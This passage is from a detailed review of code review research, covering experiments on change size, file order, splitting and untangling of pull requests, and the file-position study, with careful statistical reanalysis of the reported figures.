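Baum and colleagues were surprised by how similar the results were for the two large changes. They wondered whether they had by chance chosen two changes of about equal difficulty or whether performance levels off beyond a certain size. With only three changes, the experiment can't settle this. It also can't show whether there is a limit at 200 or 400 lines, since both large changes are over 200 lines and the small one is far below that.

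### Overload or haste

Reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, 7 on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line change. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers missed defects in the larger changes because there was too much to keep in mind or because they read less carefully.

There is good reason to suspect that participants rushed. Across all three reviews, the time they spent was the strongest predictor of how many defects they found. In the researchers' regression model, an additional hour was associated with about four more defects found, out of a total of 22, though this may be partly because people who find more defects spend longer writing remarks. The researchers may also have encouraged speed by offering three prizes of 200 euros each, with the winners drawn from participants whose efficiency was above the median. Participants trying to maximise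 defects found per hour had a reason to move on once they had found the easy ones, even if half the defects remained.

Reviewers may also have stopped because the task seemed complete. The average reviewer of a large change reported three or four bugs and missed six, but in ordinary work, finding three or four real bugs in one change would be a good result. One participant remarked on rarely seeing code that bad.

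Haste doesn't explain everything, though. People sped up between their first large review and their second, from an average of 30 minutes to 21, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. But of the 25 people who saw the 490-line change last, 10 found one pair of swapped arguments and 8 found the other, almost the same as in the group that saw it first. Although the groups were small and made up of different people, there is no sign here that hurrying made this defect harder to find.

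The working-memory explanation predicts that detection should drop most for delocalised defects, and it did drop much more steeply for them. On average, reviewers found 76 per cent of these defects in the small change, 35 per cent in the 490-line change and 21 per cent in the 233-line change. For the other defects, the figures were 50, 35 and 41 per cent. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the small change had only one delocalised defect and a harder one would have lowered the 76 per cent figure.

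If large changes overload working memory, reviewers with less of it should show the largest drop in defect detection when moving from a small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues tested this prediction, and it also failed, with no result close to statistical significance.

In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) later used the same three changes and asked participants how demanding each review had been. Their experiment mainly tested checklists, with developers recruited from an outsourcing company in India. Most had little or no experience of code review, and the 67 in the final sample found few of the defects: 12.5 per cent in the small change, 7.5 per cent in the 490-line change and 2.4 per cent in the 233-line change. As in the 2019 experiment, the longer of the two large changes was not the harder one.

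These participants spent 16 minutes on the small change and just under 20 on each of the large ones, or only about a fifth more time for 16 times as many lines. Their ratings of cognitive load, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose only from 4.6 to about 5. Participants who reported a higher load also tended to perform better, which Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had not expected. This suggests that a lack of effort or skill limited these reviewers more than an excess of information did. But the median participant found no defects in any given change, so there is little to compare.

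In both experiments, the small change always came first. Baum and colleagues used it partly as a warm-up to familiarise participants with the code and the tool before the large reviews, so tiredness or boredom may explain part of the drop. They probably don't explain all of it, because the small review took less than nine minutes on average, hardly long enough to tire anyone, and swapped arguments were no harder to find in the last review than in the one before. Practice should also have helped participants with the large changes, since by then they knew the tool and had already encountered one swap. Still, reversing the sequence for half of the participants would have removed the doubt.

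### Working memory and delocalised defects

In the memory test, participants remembered letters while doing arithmetic and scored a point for each letter they recalled, up to 50. Baum and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare these scores with the number of defects each participant found. Tau measures how often, across all pairs of participants, the person with the higher memory score also found more defects. It is 1 if this is true of every pair, −1 if it is true of none, and 0 if it is true of half.

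For delocalised defects, tau was 0.24, and chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 2 per cent of the time. Without ties, this would mean that the reviewer with the better memory found more of these defects in 62 per cent of pairs of reviewers and fewer in 38 per cent. Tau was only 0.05 for all defects and −0.01 for those a reviewer could find in a single place.

This fits the idea that people need working memory to compare distant pieces of code but not to notice a faulty line. The effect was modest, and some people with high scores found few delocalised defects, so a good memory seemed to help but not to be enough. Review time (0.44) and being a frequent reviewer (0.31) both correlated more strongly with finding delocalised defects than memory scores did. In the researchers' model, ten more points on the memory test were associated with finding about 0.9 more delocalised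 defects, and an extra half-hour of reviewing with about 0.6 more.

The experiment included only six delocalised defects, and three of them were swapped arguments, so the finding may not extend to other kinds. The participants also had unusually good memories. Their median score was 45 out of 50, which left little room to distinguish between the best and may have hidden a stronger relationship. Baum and colleagues found the weak correlation somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that reviewing skill is mostly learned and that people with average memories can still be useful reviewers.

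### Best and worst orders

For each large change, the researchers prepared four orders, two among the best according to the theory and two among the worst. One good order and one bad order kept all the parts from a file together, as ordinary review tools do. In the other two, parts from different files could be mixed. Each participant saw a different order for each of the two large changes, which allowed three comparisons. The table gives the median number of defects found per hour.

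| Comparison | People | Theoretically better order | Theoretically worse order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, files whole | 18 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Best and worst, files mixed | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Worst with files whole and worst with files mixed | 14 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 0.67 |

With files kept whole, the median for the best order was 59 per cent higher than for the worst. The p-value of 0.11 means that if order had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine. With three comparisons, the chance of getting at least one p-value this low by luck is about 30 per cent.

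With files mixed, the median number of defects found per hour was higher for the best order, but the mean was slightly higher for the worst order (9.8 against 9.4). Baum and colleagues acknowledged that this might be a statistical accident or a problem with their theory.

In the table, the worst order with files kept whole had a median of 5.5 in one group and 11.9 in another, although both groups reviewed the same two changes. This gap is about twice as large as the gap between the best order and the worst. The experiment compared each reviewer with themselves, which removes some of the variation between groups, but with 14 to 18 people per group, a few unusual reviewers can still decide the result.

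The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. Before it began, the researchers estimated that they needed at least 60 participants, assuming that they could analyse everyone together. They ended up with 50 and had to analyse the three groups separately because dropouts had left them unbalanced. In the comparison with files kept whole, they estimated the advantage of the best order at 2.7 defects an hour (95 per cent confidence interval −0.7 to 5.5). This range is approximate, since the data did not meet all the assumptions of their statistical model. It includes both a small loss and an improvement that would almost double the hourly rate. So the lack of a significant result is not evidence that order doesn't matter.

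A further 37 people dropped out during one of the large reviews, 23 of them (62 per cent) while using one of the worst orders. This is about what one would expect if order had no influence on who gave up, since 64 per cent of the large reviews by participants who finished also used a worst order. Worst orders were more common because one of the three groups saw only those.

When asked which of the two large changes was more complicated, 26 participants named the one in the theoretically worse order, 13 named the other, and 11 saw no difference. One called the worse order "pure code chaos". But participants were almost evenly divided on which change they had understood better, with 22 naming the one in the better order and 18 the other.

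Order may matter more to people with less working memory, as the theory predicts. In the comparison with files kept whole, the 11 of 18 participants with memory scores below the median found 10.1 defects an hour with the best order and 5.3 with the worst (p = 0.05). Baum and colleagues considered subgroups of this size too small for meaningful conclusions.

Alphabetical order, which review tools use, was not among the four orders tested. The experiment compared orders designed to be as good and as bad as the theory allows, and alphabetical order presumably falls somewhere between them. If so, replacing it would bring a smaller benefit than the difference between the best and worst orders, and a study would need even more participants to detect that benefit.

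## The 2019 splitting experiment: one mixed change or several separate ones

If reviewers miss more defects in large changes, authors could submit smaller ones, which is still a standard remedy. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers wanted tools to block large pull requests or make authors split them. But Baum and colleagues' experiment left open whether splitting a change improves its review.

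di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with a change that mixed two separate pieces of work. Half of the participants received it as one pull request and half as two. Those who received two reported fewer defects that weren't there, and they looked at the surrounding code more often. They did not find more of the real defects, and they did not understand the purpose of the change any better.

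### One pull request or two

The code came from JPacman, a Java imitation of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines, which Delft University of Technology uses to teach software testing. The change had about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers planted three defects in it. Part of the change was a new feature, the behaviour of one of the game's enemies. The rest was a refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. In this case, it moved a method from all the enemy classes into their shared parent class. Earlier research had suggested that a new feature mixed with a refactoring is the hardest combination to review.

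The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students. The researchers assigned them to the two groups at random, balancing the groups for experience and prior knowledge of the game's code. Everyone first added three small features to the game to get to know it. They then reviewed the change on GitHub in its default file order, with no time limit, while software recorded their screens. Both groups reviewed the same lines, one group as a single mixed change and the other as several separate changes.

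| Outcome | One mixed pull request (14 people) | Two separate pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False reports of defects | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |
| Average time to the first defect | 5.8 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 0.79 |
| Average further time to the second defect | 4.4 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 0.17 |

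Each group had 14 people looking for three defects, so the maximum was 42 detections per group. Effectiveness was 48 per cent for the mixed pull request and 40 per cent for the separate ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The real difference may also be smaller, because the researchers counted comments that pointed to a real defect, and their timing data account for only 18 of the 20 such comments in the mixed group.

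The experiment measured understanding by asking participants how far they agreed with statements about the purpose of the change, for instance that it refactored some methods. Both groups could answer correctly, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Participants given two pull requests rated the change as better structured and more logically separated, but no easier to understand or navigate.

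### Fewer false reports

The drop in false reports is the experiment's main positive result, and it is based on seven comments. In one of them, a participant objected that a loop variable was never used, although it controlled how many times the loop ran and a comment in the code explained this. Such reports waste the author's time and can lead to a change that breaks working code.

The averages and spreads reported by di Biase and colleagues imply that six people in the mixed group made one false report each, compared with one person in the other group. Their test gives p = 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.08. They also tested all six outcomes in the table without correcting for the number of tests, which they considered too small to need it. If splitting affected none of the six, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would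 be about one in six. The result is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating.

The difference in suggested improvements, nineteen against seven, is weaker evidence, although di Biase and colleagues list it among their conclusions. The number varied so much from person to person that a few reviewers who made many suggestions could have produced the difference (p = 0.4).

The screen recordings show that reviewers with the mixed pull request had looked at related code for 15 of their 26 reports of defects, real or false (58 per cent), compared with 14 of 18 (78 per cent) for those with the separate ones. Di Biase and colleagues consider this the main reason the second group made fewer false reports. Their counts give this little support, because across both groups 4 of the 29 reports from people who had looked at related code were false, compared with 3 of the 15 from people who hadn't.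 One researcher coded all the recordings and could see on the screen which version each participant had.

### Why this doesn't contradict the evidence on size

Splitting the change reduced the number of subjects in each pull request, but each reviewer still had the same amount to read. The same person reviewed both pull requests in one session and spent about as long as the reviewers of the mixed pull request. If reviewers miss defects in large changes because they run out of time, as the Cisco data may suggest, this kind of split should not affect how many they miss.

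The mixed change was also small. It had about 100 lines, well within SmartBear's limit, and took less than 15 minutes to review. Baum and colleagues measured a drop in effectiveness between changes of very different sizes, so there is little reason to expect a similar drop here.

The experiment could have missed even a considerable benefit from splitting. Because individual results varied so much, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if splitting raised the average from 1.4 defects found per person to about 2.2. An increase that large was practically impossible, because only one of the 28 participants found the third defect and the others were in effect looking for two.

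A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of splitting runs from 0.8 fewer defects found per person to 0.4 more. Di Biase and colleagues recommend separate pull requests partly because they saw no harm in them, but this interval includes substantial harm as well as a modest benefit. The recommendation may still be right for other reasons, such as being able to undo one unrelated change without the other.

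### What a decisive test would vary

A better experiment would separate the effect of mixing topics in a change from the effect of its size. Researchers could plant a dozen defects in a 600-line change and randomly assign reviewers to see it whole, divided by topic, or divided into equally small pieces without regard to topic. The mixture would be the problem if only dividing by topic helped, and size would be the problem if both divisions helped equally.

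They would also have to vary how people review the pieces. In one group, each reviewer might read all the pieces in one sitting; in another, one a day; and in a third, each piece might go to a different person. They should fix total reading time in some groups and leave it free in others, since small pull requests may help mainly by getting reviewers to spend more time. With three defects per person and results as variable as in the JPacman experiment, detecting a rise of ten percentage points in effectiveness would take about 100 people per group. More defects per person would reduce that number somewhat.

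It also matters where a change is split. Suppose the online shop's developer had submitted the billing files in one pull request and the shipping file in another. The reviewer of the second would see only the Quote.java half of the discount bug. Both pull requests would be short, but the bug would be harder to find. Dependencies between files are common. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that one of the researchers read 15 pull requests and identified 110 cases in which a reviewer has to read one changed function to understand another that calls it. In 58 of them, the two functions were in different files. Rahman and colleagues also report more later bug fixes for pull requests of two or three files than for mid-sized ones. A decisive test of splitting should therefore include delocalised defects whose halves end up in different pieces.

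### How automatic untangling works

Authors often don't separate their work, so researchers have built tools that do it for them, a task called untangling. Barnett, Bird and colleagues at Microsoft described one, ClusterChanges, in *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015). It begins with the separate regions of edited code in a diff and links two of them if any of these conditions holds:

- Both are in the same method.
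- One changes the definition of something, such as a method or a type, and the other changes a place that uses it.
- Both change a use of the same thing, which some file in the change defines but whose definition the author left alone.

If A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one group. In a random sample of 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office, nearly 42 per cent contained more than one substantial group and could potentially have been split. Barnett and colleagues then showed 20 developers how the tool had divided their own changes, and 16 agreed that the groups were correct and complete. Because these developers already understood the changes, their agreement shows that the groups make sense but not that they help reviewers find more defects.

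Such a tool would probably not split the shop's pull request. If Invoice.java, Quote.java and the test all use the new method in Discount.java, and that method uses what the author added to Level.java, all the edits belong to one group. Keeping them together is sensible because the change has a single purpose, and it avoids separating the two halves of the bug. But it also means that untangling can't help with large, coherent changes.

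Tao and Kim's *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (2015) used a broader set of rules. Their tool puts all pure formatting edits in one group, links lines that affect each other when the program runs, and links similar edits, such as five methods that all now return a copy of their data. Tao and Kim read 453 changes from four open-source projects and judged that 78 (17 per cent) dealt with more than one issue. The tool divided 54 of the 78 exactly as three human judges had.

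In Ant, one of these projects, a developer renamed a parameter but did not update the code that used it, so the new setting had no effect. The tests passed, and the developer corrected the mistake soon afterwards. Tao and Kim's tool had put those few lines in their own group, separate from the edits the developer had described, where a reviewer might have noticed them.

They also ran a user study with 18 students, each of whom reviewed six changes file by file and six others group by group. The students answered questions about each change, and their average score was 18 per cent higher when they reviewed by group (9.40 against 7.94, p = 0.01). They also took 13 per cent longer by group (41 minutes against 36), though this difference may be due to chance.

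Several features of the study favoured the grouped display. Tao and Kim used only changes that the tool had divided correctly, and based the marking partly on the judges' own divisions. Many questions asked what issues a change addressed, which a display sorted by issue partly answers. The changes were also small, at 38 lines on average. Only a few questions asked whether anything was wrong with the code, and the published scores don't separate those from the rest. These features may explain why Tao and Kim found that understanding improved, while di Biase and colleagues, who planted defects and asked easier questions about purpose, found no difference.

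Newer tools use language models, but researchers mostly still score them on how well they reproduce a reference division. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025), for example, reports that its tool, *ColaUntangle*, improved on the best earlier methods by 44 and 82 per cent on two collections of mixed changes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, object that such scores don't establish any practical benefit. They also found that between 21 and 37 per cent of the divisions made by four other methods left the program unable to run at some point between the first piece and the last.

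Their own tool checks for this. To test whether it was useful, they gave the divided history to AI agents that had to repair a faulty change. The share of successful repairs rose from 26.9 to 31.3 per cent with one model and from 30.8 to 36.0 per cent with another. However, the agents already knew which tests were failing, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether there is a defect.

### Smaller changes and time to merge

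Teams also ask for small pull requests because they expect them to get through review faster. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collected 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects. They concluded that size and time to merge are unrelated, but their figures show a weak relationship. The rank correlation was 0.26, so the larger of two randomly chosen pull requests takes longer roughly 59 per cent of the time. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across ten programming languages and was similarly weak in eight projects that used other review tools.

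A weak correlation is unsurprising, because reading takes up little of the time before a merge. The median pull request had 22 lines and took 17 hours to merge, while Baum and colleagues' participants reviewed 31 lines in under nine minutes. Most of the 17 hours presumably went to waiting for a reviewer, running tests and making corrections.

For the same reason, time to merge is a poor measure of defect detection. A 1,000-line change merges sooner if the reviewer approves it unread than if the reviewer finds ten defects in it. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that pull requests that mostly modified existing lines merged slightly sooner, and suggested that reviewers may assume the existing code is correct and check it less.

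Splitting a change can delay merging when the pieces depend on each other. Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, studied 401,256 changes in 15 projects. Developers had submitted some of these in chains, with each change building on the one before. Changes in a chain took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size. A change can't merge before the one it builds on, and a correction to an early change may force the author to update all the later ones. In one of the three groups of projects, however, changes of under 100 lines took about as long to merge in a chain as on their own. Developers may also use chains for work that is already hard to coordinate, which would account for part of the delay.

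## The 2022 file-position study: defects in the first file and in the last

Fregnan and colleagues studied how reviewers treat the last file in a multi-file pull request. They first counted review comments by file position in open-source projects. Then they ran an experiment in which they swapped two planted bugs between the first file and the last. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at ESEC/FSE 2022, a major software engineering conference.

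For one of the two bugs, the experiment found a 64 per cent difference in the odds, not the probability, of detection between the first file and the last. Later papers have reduced the results to this one figure, describing it simply as the difference in detection between the two positions.

### Comments by file position

The 219,476 pull requests came from 138 Java projects, each with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again), and 26,685 of the pull requests had review comments. Fregnan and colleagues focused on pull requests with two to ten files and ignored comments by bots. They also counted only the first comment in each discussion thread, because a thread can grow long for reasons unrelated to the file's position.

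Files near the top received more comments than files near the bottom, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.203 between position and number of comments. Slides by Alberto Bacchelli, one of the researchers, show the same decline for pull requests with two, five, seven and ten files (*From Code Review to Real-World Insights*, 2023).

Part of it could come from test files, which tend to be listed late and attract few comments. To adjust for this, the researchers used a hurdle model, which predicts whether a file gets any comments and, if it does, how many. They limited the model to pull requests with at least three files, all of them Java, and measured position as a file's place divided by the number of files, so the third of five files is at 0.6.

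The coefficients for position were −0.343 in the first part and −0.187 in the second. Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives 0.71 and 0.83, so the odds of any comment fall by about 29 per cent from the top of the list to the bottom, and the number of comments falls by about 17 per cent. The table shows the other coefficients converted in the same way.

| Difference between two otherwise similar files | Odds of any comment | Number of comments, if any |
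|---|---|---|
| At the bottom of the list instead of the top | −29% | −17% |
| A test file instead of ordinary code | −51% | −35% |
| 50 more added lines | +42% | +82% |
| One more person commenting on the pull request | +213% | +62% |

A file's position therefore matters less than whether it is a test file. A file with a 20 per cent chance of receiving a comment at the top of the list would have about a 15 per cent chance at the bottom.

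The figures for position are slightly too high for a real list, because the first of five files is at 0.2 rather than 0. The odds fall by 24 per cent and the number of comments by 14 per cent between the first and last of five files. The second part of the model also fits a distribution and then excludes zeros from it, so the average number of comments on files that have any falls by somewhat less than the figure in the table.

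Authors usually change their code in response to comments during a review, and those changes could affect where later comments appear. Fregnan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the code as first submitted and the comments on that version. The odds of a comment still fell by 20 per cent from top to bottom, and the number of comments by 17 per cent, so later rounds of review do not fully explain the decline.

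Early and late files may still differ in other ways. For instance, Java programmers often begin the name of a base class with "Abstract", which puts it near the top of its folder. Reviewers may comment more on such a class because other classes depend on it. The model adjusts for the number of changed lines but not for how important they are.

List position is also an imperfect guide to reading order, since Bouraffa and colleagues found that reviewers' comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6 per cent of pull requests. If some reviewers read the bottom file first, the comment counts will understate the effect of reading a file late. Bagirov and colleagues (2023) also studied the decline at a company, in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, so it isn't limited to open-source projects. But none of these comment counts can show whether reviewers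 miss more defects in later files.

### Two bugs that swap places

For the experiment, Fregnan and colleagues wrote a small Java change for a shop, with five files of similar length. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. The first bug, which they called the corner case, was in the code that sets a customer's discount:

```java
// Customers at level 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount.
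if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
```

The condition should include level 2, but ">" excludes it, so those customers pay full price. The second bug, the missing break, was in the code that calculates shipping costs:

```java
case "UK": shippingCost = shippingCost * 1.27;
default:   shippingCost = shippingCost * 2;
```

In Java, the program continues from one case into the next unless a "break" statement stops it. Without a "break" after the first line, the program multiplies the cost for a British customer by 1.27 and then by 2.

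A reviewer can find either bug without opening another file, so neither is a delocalised defect. The researchers made sure the two faulty files were unconnected and minimised links between non-adjacent files, so that participants would have little reason to read the files out of order.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 56 saw the corner case in the first file and the missing break in the last, and the other group of 50 saw the reverse. They renamed the files so that the list was alphabetical for both groups, as reviewers would expect. They asked participants to review the change as they normally would and did not mention that it contained bugs.

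| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 | 0.35 |

Participants found both bugs more often in the first file, but only the difference for the corner case was statistically significant.

Finding the bug in the first file didn't appear to make reviewers less likely to find the one in the last. Across both groups, 60 people found the bug in the first file, and 26 of them (43 per cent) also found the one in the last. Of the 46 who missed the first, 16 (35 per cent) found the last. These results don't support the possible explanation that reviewers miss the bug in the last file because they stop looking once they have found one.

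### How 61 and 36 per cent become "64% lower odds"

When the corner case was in the first file, 34 people found it and 22 didn't, so the odds of finding it were 34/22, or 1.55. When it was in the last file, 18 found it and 32 didn't, so the odds were 18/32, or 0.56. Dividing 0.56 by 1.55 gives 0.36, so the odds were 64 per cent lower when it was in the last file.

The probability of detection fell from 61 to 36 per cent, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41 per cent in relative terms. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 43 points. Fregnan and colleagues also adjusted for experience, interruptions and time spent on the review, which hardly changed the result (62 per cent lower odds).

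The study's abstract correctly gives the 64 per cent figure as lower odds for one type of defect. Rahman and colleagues later write in *Does Order Matter?* that bugs in the first file were 64 per cent more likely to be detected than those in the last, and in *Breaking the Alphabet* that developers were 64 per cent less likely to detect defects in the last file. These claims can't both be right, because a fall of 64 per cent would make detection almost three times as likely in the first file. The correct figures are that the corner-case bug was 69 per cent more likely to be detected in the first file than in the last, or 41 per cent less likely in the last than in the first. Both papers also omit that the result applies to only one of the two bugs.

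Bacchelli's slides invert the odds ratio to 2.75 and describe reviewers as "175% more likely" to find the corner case in the first file. This treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, but the ratio of probabilities was 1.69. The same misreading is common in medicine, according to *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*.

### Does the effect depend on the kind of bug?

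Fregnan and colleagues concluded that position affected detection of the corner case but not of the missing break. They suggested that the results differed because the corner case takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that the two disagree, whereas an experienced programmer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern. One participant reported looking for break statements in every such block out of habit.

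This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because a significant result for one bug and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the effects differ. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (Gelman, 2005) illustrates the mistake with two invented experiments. The estimated effects are 25 and 10, each with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

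These numbers are almost the same as Gelman's. Putting a bug in the first file raised detection by 25 percentage points for the corner case and 9 for the missing break, each with a standard error of just under 10. The two effects differ by 16 points, and a difference at least that large would occur about 27 per cent of the time if the true effects were equal.

Across both groups, 52 people found the corner case and 50 found the missing break, so the corner case wasn't the harder bug overall. Position may still affect how often people find each bug differently, but the labels "easy" and "demanding" are doubtful.

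Bacchelli's slides give the missing break the "same likelihood" of detection, 42 per cent, whether its file came first or last. But in the published counts, reviewers found it 52 per cent of the time when its file came first and 43 per cent when it came last. The experiment had too few people to tell whether that nine-point gap was real.

The researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed 92 participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, which appears far too few for a comparison of two groups. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and the usual formula requires nearly 400 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 106 people in total, the chance is less than 20 per cent. The odds ratio for the missing break was 1.44, so the experiment would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

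### Combining the two bugs

The experiment can't show that the two bugs behave differently, so it makes sense to look at them together. Fregnan and colleagues didn't do this, but they published how many people found each combination of bugs. The totals in the last row were calculated from those counts for this report.

| Group | Found only the bug in the first file | Found only the bug in the last file | Found both | Found neither |
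|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case first (56 people) | 19 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Missing break first (50 people) | 15 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Both groups | 34 | 16 | 26 | 30 |

People who found both bugs or neither provide no evidence about position. Of the other 50, 34 found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the one in the last, a ratio of about two to one in each group. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. The study compares each person's results on the two files, so the finding doesn't depend on one group having better reviewers. The two bugs were also about equally hard overall.

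In total, participants found 57 per cent of the bugs in the first file (60 of 106) and 40 per cent of those in the last (42 of 106). This 17-point drop is smaller than the 25-point drop on which the headline figure is usually based, but it is probably a better estimate for bugs of this general kind because it uses all the data. The headline figure uses only the bug that showed the larger effect, and the larger of two noisy estimates is more likely to be too high than too low.

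### Time on screen and what participants believed

The review tool recorded which files were visible on each participant's screen. On average, the first file was visible for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, or 29 per cent less (p = 0.002). The difference was significant in both groups, so a longer reading time for one of the files doesn't fully explain it.

Visible time is only a rough measure of reading time, because several files can be on screen at once and a participant may be looking at something else. A review presumably begins with the first file on screen, so any time spent settling in would count towards that file.

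Total review time did not predict whether a participant found either bug, although in Baum and colleagues' experiment it was the best predictor of how many defects people found. The results may differ because participants in that experiment had 22 defects to find, while those in the 2022 study had only two. Someone in the 2022 study could spend an extra quarter of an hour on three files that contained no planted bug.

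The results fit fading attention better than a shortage of working memory. Neither bug required participants to remember another file, and Baum and colleagues found practically no link between working memory scores and finding this kind of defect. Still, Fregnan and colleagues did not measure working memory, and participants may have just wanted to finish.

After the review, the researchers revealed both bugs and asked participants whether position might have influenced their results. Most said no (72.6 per cent for the corner case and 76.4 per cent for the missing break). Fregnan and colleagues present this as a mismatch between what developers believe affects their reviews and what actually does.

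That interpretation is too strong, because position can affect a group's results without affecting most of its members. If moving a file to the end never helps anyone find a bug in it, a drop of 25 percentage points means that position decides the outcome for about 25 people in every 100. The other 75 or so would find the corner case in both places or miss it in both, and would be right to say that position made no difference. Their share is close to the 72.6 per cent who said so.

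The participants who said no weren't necessarily those 75. No participant saw the change in both orders, so they could only guess whether the order had affected them. The percentage who said no doesn't by itself show that developers are unaware of the effect.

Developers are also less certain when asked about their reviews in general than about one particular review. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 537 reviewers who follow alphabetical order said whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Only 158 (29 per cent) said no, while 42 said yes and 337 said maybe. These answers aren't good evidence of an effect either, because "maybe" is easy to choose when a question covers an entire career.

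### Jones's reanalysis

Fregnan and colleagues published their data in an *Artefacts Package* (2022) so others could check the results. In *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), Derek Jones fitted new models to the data from both the pull requests and the experiment.

For pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment, Jones estimated that each file received 16 per cent fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file would receive about half as many as the first. The decline is steeper than in the original hurdle model. One likely reason is that Jones did not separate Java code from other files, such as configuration, while Fregnan and colleagues used only all-Java pull requests. Files that reviewers rarely comment on would make the decline look steeper if they tend to come later.

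The model explained 36 per cent of the variation in the number of comments, and Jones described it as a rough guide. It didn't include a measure of each file's importance. An important file may attract both more commenters and more comments, so the strong association between the two doesn't show that adding a reviewer would produce more comments.

Jones analysed both bugs from the experiment in a single model. Participants were much more likely to find the bug in the first file, an advantage equivalent to about three years of Java experience. The two bugs did not differ significantly in how likely participants were to find them. This supports treating them as equally hard to find, but it doesn't test whether file position affects them equally.

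However, the model explained almost none of the variation in who found what, and Jones called the effects tiny compared with whatever other factors were involved. In the combined counts, position barely helps to predict whether a given participant found a given bug. Someone who didn't know the bug's position would do best to guess "missed" every time, and would be right 52 per cent of the time. Someone who knew it could guess "found" for the first file and "missed" for the last, and would be right 58 per cent of the time.

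The word "tiny" understates a drop from 57 to 40 per cent. A team that reviews thousands of changes can benefit from a higher average without being able to predict each result. The low figure does show that most of the difference between finding and missing a bug has other causes, which neither analysis identified. Jones suggested having each person review many pairs of files, which would reduce the influence of chance and show how performance changes with practice.

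### Whether a different order would catch more bugs

The experiment compared two file orders, each with one bug in the first file and the other in the last. It was designed to test whether position affects which bug people find, but it provides little evidence about whether a better order would increase the total number found.

Reviewers who had the corner case first found 1.04 bugs each on average, compared with 0.88 for those who had the missing break first. The gap of 0.16 equals the 16-point difference between the two position effects, because reversing the files makes reviewers more likely to find one bug and less likely to find the other. If position affects both bugs equally, these changes cancel out in the total. Like the difference between the bugs, the gap could easily be chance.

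A similar argument applies to ordinary pull requests. If every file is equally likely to contain a bug, and position affects all bugs in the same way, changing the order only changes which bugs reviewers miss. Reviewers can find more bugs in total if a tool puts the files most likely to contain bugs at the top. Fregnan and colleagues propose something similar, showing the more critical files first, but they didn't test it. A team might also prefer to catch a serious bug in the payment code over a harmless one elsewhere, even if the total stays the same.

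Baum and colleagues' theory predicts that code is easier to understand when related files are next to each other, so order could also raise the total that way. This experiment couldn't detect such a benefit, because the researchers had minimized the connections between files.

They also tested only the first and last file positions. Detection might fall steadily from the first file to the fifth, or stay level until reviewers lose patience near the end. The effect may be larger in a change with 30 files than in this one, which had five files and about 250 lines. The experiment can't show how much larger, or whether the results apply to other programming languages.

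The participants may not be typical. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 remained after the researchers excluded anyone who didn't complete every step, or who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Some of the others probably looked only at the first page. But people who give up halfway through an experiment may also be the ones who skim the last file at work, and then the real effect would be larger. On the other hand, participants had no responsibility for the code, and some may have taken less care with the last file than they would if they had to deal with its bugs later.

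## Sorting files differently: the IntelliJ IDEA study and what reviewers do and want

If reviewers look hardest at the top of the list, a review tool could put the files that most need review there. But it is hard to know which files those are before anyone has read them. One simple guess is that they are the files with the most edited lines. Bagirov and colleagues tested this guess in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, using JetBrains' own reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, its development environment.

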